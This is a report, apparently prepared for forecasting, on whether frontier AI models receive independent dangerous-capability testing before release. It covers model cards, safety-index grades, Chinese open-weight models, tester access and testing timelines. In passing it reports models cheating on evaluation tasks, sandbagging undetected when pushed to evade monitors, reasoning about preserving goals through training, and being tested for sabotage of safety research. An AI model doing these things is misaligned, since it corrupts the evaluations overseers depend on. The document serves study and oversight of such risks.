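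However, a developer could easily keep publishing cards for its second-tier models without having outsiders test them, and reserve scarce outside testers for its best model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's frontier model and Sol its model for everyday work. If outside testing ever depends on that distinction, models that count as "frontier" under the wide definition will be released without it every year.

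### Late reports and unnamed testers

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published its model card on August 20, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company in the meantime. xAI gave no detailed reason for the delay, though Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

His reply concerned xAI's own tests. The only evidence about outside tests is what xAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey. xAI said it had commissioned external testing and that the testers had a version of the model without safety training or filters. It also said they had finished before its staff began using the model widely. If so, these testers had better access than most of Google's or OpenAI's. xAI said the testers could publish after a company review, but it didn't name them.

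xAI's claim deserves some weight, because a company inventing a test could have given a vaguer answer. Publishing the model card late also doesn't show that the testing was late. But nobody can check the claim without knowing who the testers were or what they found, and the institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies report. xAI's later conduct makes the claim harder to rely on. The Grok 4.1 card specifies no external testing, and in 2026 the company failed for the first time to return the survey.

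Google didn't name its testers in 2025 either, but it named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The change is valuable because a named organisation can contradict the developer. Even OpenAI sometimes leaves names out. In the summary of its GPT-5.6 preview card, it credits "external testers" with helping to find gaps in the safeguards, without naming them there.

That preview also shows that a company can reverse the usual order and publish a model's card before releasing the model to the public. *GPT-5.6* describes how OpenAI did this. Outsiders could read about the model's risks before most people had access, and OpenAI kept testing in the meantime. Google and xAI could have done the same with their flagship models in 2025, since both companies were free to preview them with a small group first.

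### Stronger versions of a tested model

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its main models, which spend more computation on each answer. When it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, the system card covered only Thinking. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2 Pro without its own card in December 2025. Two researchers noticed the gap after accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro. The model scored 78.3% without tools on questions about scientific figures, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's later score with tools. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model for some hazardous biology work for about two months, with no published safety tests.

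When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card because the two shared an underlying model. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explained that GPT-5 Pro was GPT-5 Thinking with parallel computation, so it considered the results for Thinking "strong proxies" and didn't repeat the whole set of tests. As far as outsiders can tell, a Pro model produces several lines of reasoning and selects or combines the best.

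On this account, there is no second model to test, and a determined user could get some of the same benefit by asking the ordinary model many times. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A Pro version that made eight attempts and always recognised a successful one would therefore look far more dangerous than the ordinary version in a test that allowed one answer. The gap narrows if testers give the ordinary model many tries and count any success, as OpenAI does in some of its own tests. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges by whether at least one of 12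 attempts succeeded.

OpenAI's explanation is therefore convincing only when the tests allowed for repeated attempts. The company seems to accept this. It ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro because GPT-5 Thinking was close to a risk threshold and more computation might have pushed the model over it. By the release of GPT-5.5, it had a policy of testing Pro separately when the extra computation could materially change the risks. There is no public sign that OpenAI checked this for GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro and decided the difference was small.

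The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra also came with a separate Astra Pro for paying users. A forecaster who counts each Pro version as a separate release should expect a disputed case with nearly every OpenAI flagship.

### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathers public evidence and company survey answers, and a panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades. The panel includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a youth advocacy group.

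Each panellist decides how much each indicator should count and gives a company one grade for the whole domain. The institute averages those grades. One of the six indicators under "risk assessment" is outside testing before release. It covers who the testers were, how much access they had, and how free they were to choose their methods and publish their findings.

| Company and model | Overall grade | Risk assessment | What the index records about outside tests |
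|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | C+ | AISI tested cyberattack and alignment; Anthropic wrote its own summary of the findings |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C | C+ | Two government institutes and three private groups tested biology, cyberattack or scheming; they finished after broad internal use had begun |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | C+ | Three paid groups tested four areas of risk with filters off; Google wrote the summaries |
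| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | D+ | Eight organisations took part, and testing finished before broad internal use |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | F | D- | The card specifies none |

The institute's text gives OpenAI an overall C+, but its table gives a C. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and the table appears to round down for every company. Of the other four companies, three are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French. The index found no outside test before release for any of their models.

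The grades don't reliably show whether outsiders tested a model. Meta reported more outside organisations than Anthropic did but got a much lower grade for risk assessment, because the panel was also grading the companies' own tests. The number of outside organisations can mislead too. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested how well Meta's Muse Spark resisted harmful requests and jailbreaks, but Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI the year before. Some of the other organisations helped design and interpret biology tests. The work of Apollo Research and Irregular is the best reason to count Muse Spark as tested by outsiders.

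The institute's politics probably have little effect on this part of the index, because the entries on outside testing consist mostly of names and conditions that the companies supplied. There is fair reason to distrust the overall grades, since companies get credit elsewhere in the index for answering the institute's survey and endorsing its superintelligence statement. The bigger weakness of the testing entries is that they can be hard to match to one model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the institute filled in details from the report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so it is unclear whether outsiders repeated every test on the newer model.

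The index also applied a stricter test, which was whether the developer had commissioned an outside expert to check its own safety evaluations and its interpretation of the results. It found no such review for any of the nine companies' assessed models.

### The count

Under the strict reading, seven of the 22 releases count as untested: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Four more are unclear. The outside tests that the index lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about misaligned behaviour, and it's debatable whether they measured a dangerous capability. METR had early versions of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it's unclear which model the outsiders tested and how much of their findings Google published.

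Under the lenient reading, only Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as released without third-party evaluation, because the public had it before any outside tester is known to have had it. Llama 4 and GPT-4.1 don't count because they weren't the best models of their time. Grok 4 counts as tested by outsiders because xAI says it was, and Grok 4.1 inherits that test because it performed similarly on biology. The two Pro models inherit any outside tests of the Thinking models, assuming there were some.

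| Year | Releases | Untested, strict | Unclear, strict | Untested, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Several of these models are in the table only because people complained about them, so a forecaster can't apply the rate of seven in 22 to future releases. The fall from 2025 to 2026 is also partly an artefact, because the 2026 releases are mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best records. Later models from Google, Meta and xAI could add to the count.

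Asking whether each year had at least one untested release is safer, and this is how the Metaculus question works. For 2025 the answer is Yes under both readings, and it would stay Yes under the strict one even if three of the six cases were mistaken. For 2026 the answer under the strict reading is Yes only because of GPT-5.4 Pro, unless one of the unclear cases or a missing model also counts. A forecaster who thinks more computation doesn't make a new model would find no clear case among these 14 releases.

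## Chinese developers and models with downloadable weights

Under the strict reading, the answer for 2026 is a much clearer Yes when models with downloadable weights, or open-weight models, are counted. Among the large American developers' releases alone, the answer depends on how to treat GPT-5.4 Pro. But three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and Moonshot, released open-weight models that year that were probably less than a year behind the best, and at least three of those models had no known outside test of dangerous capabilities before public release.

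Chinese companies released at least six flagship models with downloadable weights in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The AI Safety Index found no outside test before release for models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. If these companies don't change their testing practices, the forecast for 2029 depends largely on whether their models will count as frontier.

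### Four releases, one by one

| Release | First public access | Outside test before that | Outside tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | None known | CAISI, AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | None known | CAISI, AISI, two security firms |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026; weights by July 27 | None known | AISI and CAISI jointly, before the weights came out |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026; weights August 25 | Trials with Chinese universities and security firms | CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular, Apollo Research and Japan's AI Safety Institute |

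The table leaves out Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo. Their absence isn't evidence of whether outsiders tested them, so a forecaster should check their model cards before counting them as tested or untested.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai itself reported no benchmark results on the model's cyberattack capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

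Whether Kimi K3 counts as tested depends on which event counts as the release. Moonshot launched the model on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. On July 23 the British and American institutes published a joint cyber test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. K3 counts as untested because outsiders examined it after its public launch. But they did so before anyone could download it, so a forecaster who treats the weights as a second release would count that release as tested.

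GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got controlled access in the meantime (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai released the weights on August 25, three days earlier than planned (noze, *GLM-5.3*). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Paying customers apparently didn't have to wait, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and a paid interface as available while the weights were still under review.

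Before the announcement, Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security groups had joined Z.ai in trials of GLM-5.3, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. These trials are enough for GLM-5.3 to count as tested under the lenient reading.

Under the strict reading, it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 received a third-party evaluation. The work with partners was a joint bug hunt, and Axios attributes the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so it's uncertain how much they show about GLM-5.3. Tsinghua may not be independent, since its researchers founded Z.ai. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, credits outsiders with running two benchmarks, one on programming and one on professional work. Z.ai ran the cyber tests itself, and the card reports nothing from the partners' review.

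### How far behind the best closed models

Whether this matters for the forecast depends on how close these models are to the frontier. CAISI measures the distance with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI estimates θ and δ from the results of many benchmarks, finds the American model with a similar capability score and counts the months between the two releases.

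By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own results put the model only two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that aren't public, which a developer can't easily train for. But a forecaster can't assume that Metaculus will use CAISI's estimate. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. CAISI judged the same model to be about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.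 Anyone who uses a public leaderboard will therefore count more open-weight models as frontier than someone who uses CAISI's estimates.

In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, but on a long simulated network attack it only matched one almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warned that open-weight developers might not reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

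The overall gap has probably narrowed since the spring. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on a general index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

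The table applies three possible cut-offs to the models that have an overall estimate in months. Raschka's figures show where each model stood in December, not on its release date.

| Model | Estimated overall gap | Frontier at three months? | At six months? | At twelve months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months (CAISI) | No | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months (CAISI) | No | Borderline | Yes |
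| Ergo | About 6 months (Raschka) | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months (Raschka) | Borderline | Yes | Yes |

All four models count as frontier under a twelve-month cutoff, but none clearly does under a three-month cutoff, where the answer would depend on small differences between benchmarks. Given their scores, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would probably qualify under a six-month cutoff, and K3 alone would then be enough for a Yes in 2026. Whether K3 counts also depends on the field, since it was nearly level with the best models on general work but well behind them in cyberattack.

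### What testers found after release

K3's cyber results were far below those of the leading American models. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

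K3 completed the whole path, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so this shows only that K3 could attack small, weakly protected systems. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Such attacks are also becoming cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

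GLM-5.3 came out a month after K3 and was considerably stronger. Z.ai measured its score on ExploitBench at 54.4%, compared with 32.2% for K3 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI published an outside cyber assessment on September 17, 23 days after the weights came out. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai with an interest in that comparison, but CAISI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2, which did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

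Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding planted flaws in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. High scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar software.

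Japan's AI Safety Institute released its own evaluation on October 30 and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). Apollo Research reported in October that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

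Most of this work concerns hacking, and much less is known about biology. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI scored only compliance and detail, not correctness, so the test doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a pathogen.

### China's filing and security review

China requires a review before launch, but it mostly covers other risks. Under the government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process.

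A national standard sets out how to do the assessment and lists 31 risks. Most concern what a model says or whose rights it infringes, such as threats to state power, discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. The company can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else. The regulator's officials also put their own questions to the service, and this check is independent of the developer.

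This review doesn't count as a test of dangerous capabilities under either reading, because a model that answers political questions as the regulator wants may still be able to break into a computer network. The measures also apply to services for the public in China, so they don't clearly cover a developer that only publishes weights. If China added tests for cyberattack or biological weapons by 2029 and confirmed them for each model, many releases that now look untested would count as tested under the lenient reading. For now, the review seems to replace company policy. The Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published safety framework and that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

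### Why a late test is worth less for open weights

If outsiders find a problem in a closed model after launch, the developer can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. The US Commerce Department had Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. No government could do the same to GLM-5.3, because people have already downloaded its weights. Its page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts them, has shown 410,074 downloads in one month, and users have published 37 compressed versions. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modify or use the model.

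The safeguards are also weaker from the start. Filters and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model, and AISI says that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse. CAISI tried to get past the safeguards only with prompts and didn't alter the models, so its safeguard scores are a best case. The most useful test of an open-weight model would be run before release on a version with its refusals removed, since someone will soon make that version. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss.

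Developers can't be sure what such a test would find. In the model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, and it also became much better at exploiting them.

Arguably, an open-weight model rarely brings a wholly new danger, because it repeats what closed models could do some months earlier. Irregular saw the same progress in closed models from GPT-5.2 onwards. Outsiders had tested several of those, so defenders knew roughly what was coming, and some had a head start. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is a good argument against panic over each new release but a less persuasive reason to skip testing, because defenders also need to know when an open-weight model has caught up.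 CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 three weeks after the weights became available to download.

### Open inspection and safer training

Supporters of open weights can fairly claim that open models get the most independent scrutiny. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to rely on Z.ai for access. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had published evaluations within about a week of the model's release. Little-known groups can evaluate open models too. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3 for misaligned behaviour and published all its logs and settings so that others could repeat the work.

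Such work comes closer to Adan and colleagues' definition of independent evaluation than most private pre-launch tests do. If the Metaculus question requires evaluation before release, however, none of this work counts. The question could therefore resolve Yes in 2029 because of a model that outsiders later examined more thoroughly than many closed ones.

Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they release its weights. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Removing material from training should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, since the model never learns some of what an attacker wants. But anyone with the weights and suitable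 data can try to teach it the missing material, and finding out how hard that is requires testing.

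## How a test before release is arranged and how it gets cut short

Because outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, the developer largely decides what they see and for how long. The two sides usually start by agreeing on a scope, a contract and security terms. The tester then gets a checkpoint, runs tests on it and tries to draw out the model's full ability. The tester sends preliminary findings, the developer replies, and one or both publish an account. The test can become a formality at any of these steps, even when both sides mean well.

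### Scope, contract and security terms

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, treats outside assessments as a supplement to two rounds of internal work, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards. Its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended and says outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability.

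The scope of a test can still be narrow. When METR tested GPT-5, it considered only the threats of automated AI research, uncontrolled replication and sabotage. It did not assess the model's alignment or the risk of misuse for chemical and biological weapons. This division of work was reasonable because OpenAI had other testers for biology. But a developer that hired only one such group could report a third-party evaluation while leaving most of the dangers unexamined.

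Brundage and colleagues say that contracts between developers and testers are custom-written, that outsiders seldom see the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what the testers publish.

Security terms protect the developer's secrets, but testers also need to keep their questions secret. If a developer stores the questions, it can train its next model on them, and that model will then score higher because it has already seen them. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that Anthropic used settings that retain no data from outside tests and that Google neither logged nor kept testers' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offered the same on request, where technically feasible.

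Besides relying on such promises, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A large gap would suggest the model had seen the other tasks in training. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tell which questions to train for.

### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on the tester's own data). White-box access is full access to the internals. Most outside tests are black-box tests, but these vary widely depending on which safeguards the developer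 removes and whether the tester can read the model's reasoning.

| Access | What the tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface with all safeguards | What a customer could get with similar effort | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Filters off, learned refusals intact | What the model does if someone gets past the filters | Its ability on tasks it refuses |
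| No filters and no learned refusals | Roughly what the underlying model can do | How well the safeguards work |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a failure looks like inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance | Whatever the model leaves out of its written reasoning |
| Fine-tuning and answer probabilities | A more reliable upper limit on ability, and more precise scores | Some hidden behaviours that only the internals would reveal |
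| Internal test results and staff answers | Whether the outside findings fit the developer's own | Whether the developer has left anything out |

SecureBio's 2026 work shows the value of removing learned refusals. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI turned off the biology filters but left the model's own refusals in place. The model fully or partly refused 23% of SecureBio's attempts at a task about evading DNA-order screening. It refused so often on most of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. The refusals weren't reliable evidence of safety either, since the model sometimes declined a task and then completed it anyway.

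For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version without learned refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task outright, while the version without refusals set a new record on it. In the large majority of attempts, that version found a known way to get past a commercial screening algorithm, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. SecureBio could not have learned how well the model does this task from the launch candidate alone.

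Seeing the probability a model assigns to each answer can spare testers slow, repeated sampling. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, a tester needs about 100 attempts to measure that rate with a standard error of five percentage points, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. On a multiple-choice question, a tester who can see the answer probabilities can read the success rate directly. They help much less with long, multi-step tasks.

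Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with grey-box access could work out details of a model's architecture, and that a leak about weak points in the filters would help attackers. They think existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements, can handle most of these risks. They consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" and recommend it for releases with significant jumps in capability. Their case is fairly strong because developers have already let some outsiders fine-tune models or see answer probabilities. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

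Developers can easily share internal information, but outside evaluators have trouble verifying it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the company's agent software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. For GPT-5, it also assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict its own. Asking for such an assurance can reveal a gap in the outside test, but only if the developer answers honestly and has tested the model thoroughly enough itself. Evaluators embedded at the developer could check more of this information themselves.

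### Test runs and drawing out full ability

The first score a tester gets is often too low. Evaluators can raise it with better prompts, tools and agent software, or more computation, and they call this work elicitation. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. A determined attacker would correct such mistakes or let the model try again, but a tester with a few days may have to record a failure.

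Charnock and colleagues conclude that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. These testers must rely on public benchmarks and methods they already have, and usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. A low score from such a test could mean the model is weak or that the tester ran out of time.

Usage caps have a similar effect. Google capped requests from the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though at higher limits than its customers had. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it set no limits for outside evaluators. Caps matter most when a tester is looking for rare behaviour. If a model does nothing wrong in *n* independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Three hundred clean runs therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, which isn't very reassuring for a model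 that will carry out millions of tasks.

Giving testers more time doesn't always produce a usable score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, but excluding the runs in which the model cheated meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described SecureBio's tests as the only independent results available for the GPT-5.6 models at the time. When a developer relies on two or three testers, one failed measurement can leave an area of risk without an outside score.

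A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. That doesn't show the model held back in any real evaluation. But reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch sandbagging, so a low score from a short test is weaker evidence than it was a year earlier. Fine-tuning the model and examining its internals might help, but outside testers rarely get that kind of access.

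### Findings, reply and publication

Preliminary findings are useful only if the developer has time to act on them. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives the dates for several METR tests. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before launch. For OpenAI's o1-preview, METR finished testing on September 9, 2024, three days before launch. In three to six days, a developer could adjust a filter or postpone the launch, but it could hardly retrain the model and have outsiders test it again.

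The developer then checks the findings for errors and confidential details. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual mistakes without influencing the conclusions. SecureBio similarly lets developers point out confidential business information but not remove unfavourable results, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

System cards give testers less control. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows testers its summary of their work so they can confirm the facts, but has the final say on what goes into the card. Google went further with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside testers chose their own methods and collected the model's outputs, but Google's staff reviewed those outputs, rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports.

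Contract excerpts published by OpenAI require testers to get written approval before they publish or disclose their work. Confidential information includes the outputs of any "non-public model", which means any version that the general public can't use on the planned publication date. Once a model is released, anyone can test the public version and publish the results freely. Early checkpoints and versions without refusals normally stay private, so OpenAI keeps control over the results that reveal most about a model's underlying abilities. One excerpt ends the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

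In practice, OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, as well as METR's unflattering post on GPT-5.6 Sol. These approvals count in OpenAI's favour, though outsiders wouldn't know about a report it had blocked.

Some evaluators try to protect themselves by publishing separately. SecureBio, for example, releases its own report or statement alongside the company's so that its findings don't appear out of context. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and give enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits.

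### How long testers have had

Two documents give 20 business days as a benchmark for testing time. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least that long as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Code is voluntary because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, covering access, conflicts of interest, the tester's control over the analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information. It is more tentative about time, calling at least 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

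The table compares documented periods with that yardstick. miclchen compiled most of them with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. The last column converts each period into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Model | Tester | Documented period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
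| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | About 5 |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release | 15 to 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
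| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from November 13 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | October 26 to November 13 | 15 |

The median is about six weekdays, less than a third of the 20-weekday yardstick. Only METR's access to GPT-5 may have lasted that long, if METR kept it until launch day, which is unclear. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra was relatively long, but SecureBio had the later versions for only six weekdays before its final report.

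The periods in the table show no clear trend, since the shortest and one of the longest both date from 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the date of METR's observations doesn't show how long METR had the model.

These figures come from a biased sample. miclchen included only tests with a stated or approximate duration and warns that many others have none. Some developers may leave out short periods because they look bad, while government institutes may not disclose long ones. Evaluators who felt rushed have a reason to say so. If half of all tests took a week and half took a month, and the public learned the length of 60% of the short ones but only 20% of the long ones, three-quarters of the documented tests would be short. Every row also involves OpenAI or Anthropic.

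The longest periods that other companies reported are hard to check because the companies didn't name the testers. Google told the Future of Life Institute that one tester had continuous access to Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4.

Twenty days of access is not always necessary or sufficient for a good test. A tester who already has suitable tests can learn a lot about a modest update in a week, and the developer may change the model so much in four weeks that the early results no longer apply. The 20-day figure is more convincing for a model with new abilities, because the tester may have to invent tests for them. The length of a test doesn't affect how a release counts in the Metaculus question, since neither the strict nor the lenient reading sets a minimum. For the forecast, short access matters mainly when the tester runs out of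 time and reports nothing.

### Three days with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. AISI had tested an early snapshot over three working days to find out whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. AISI compared the model with Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

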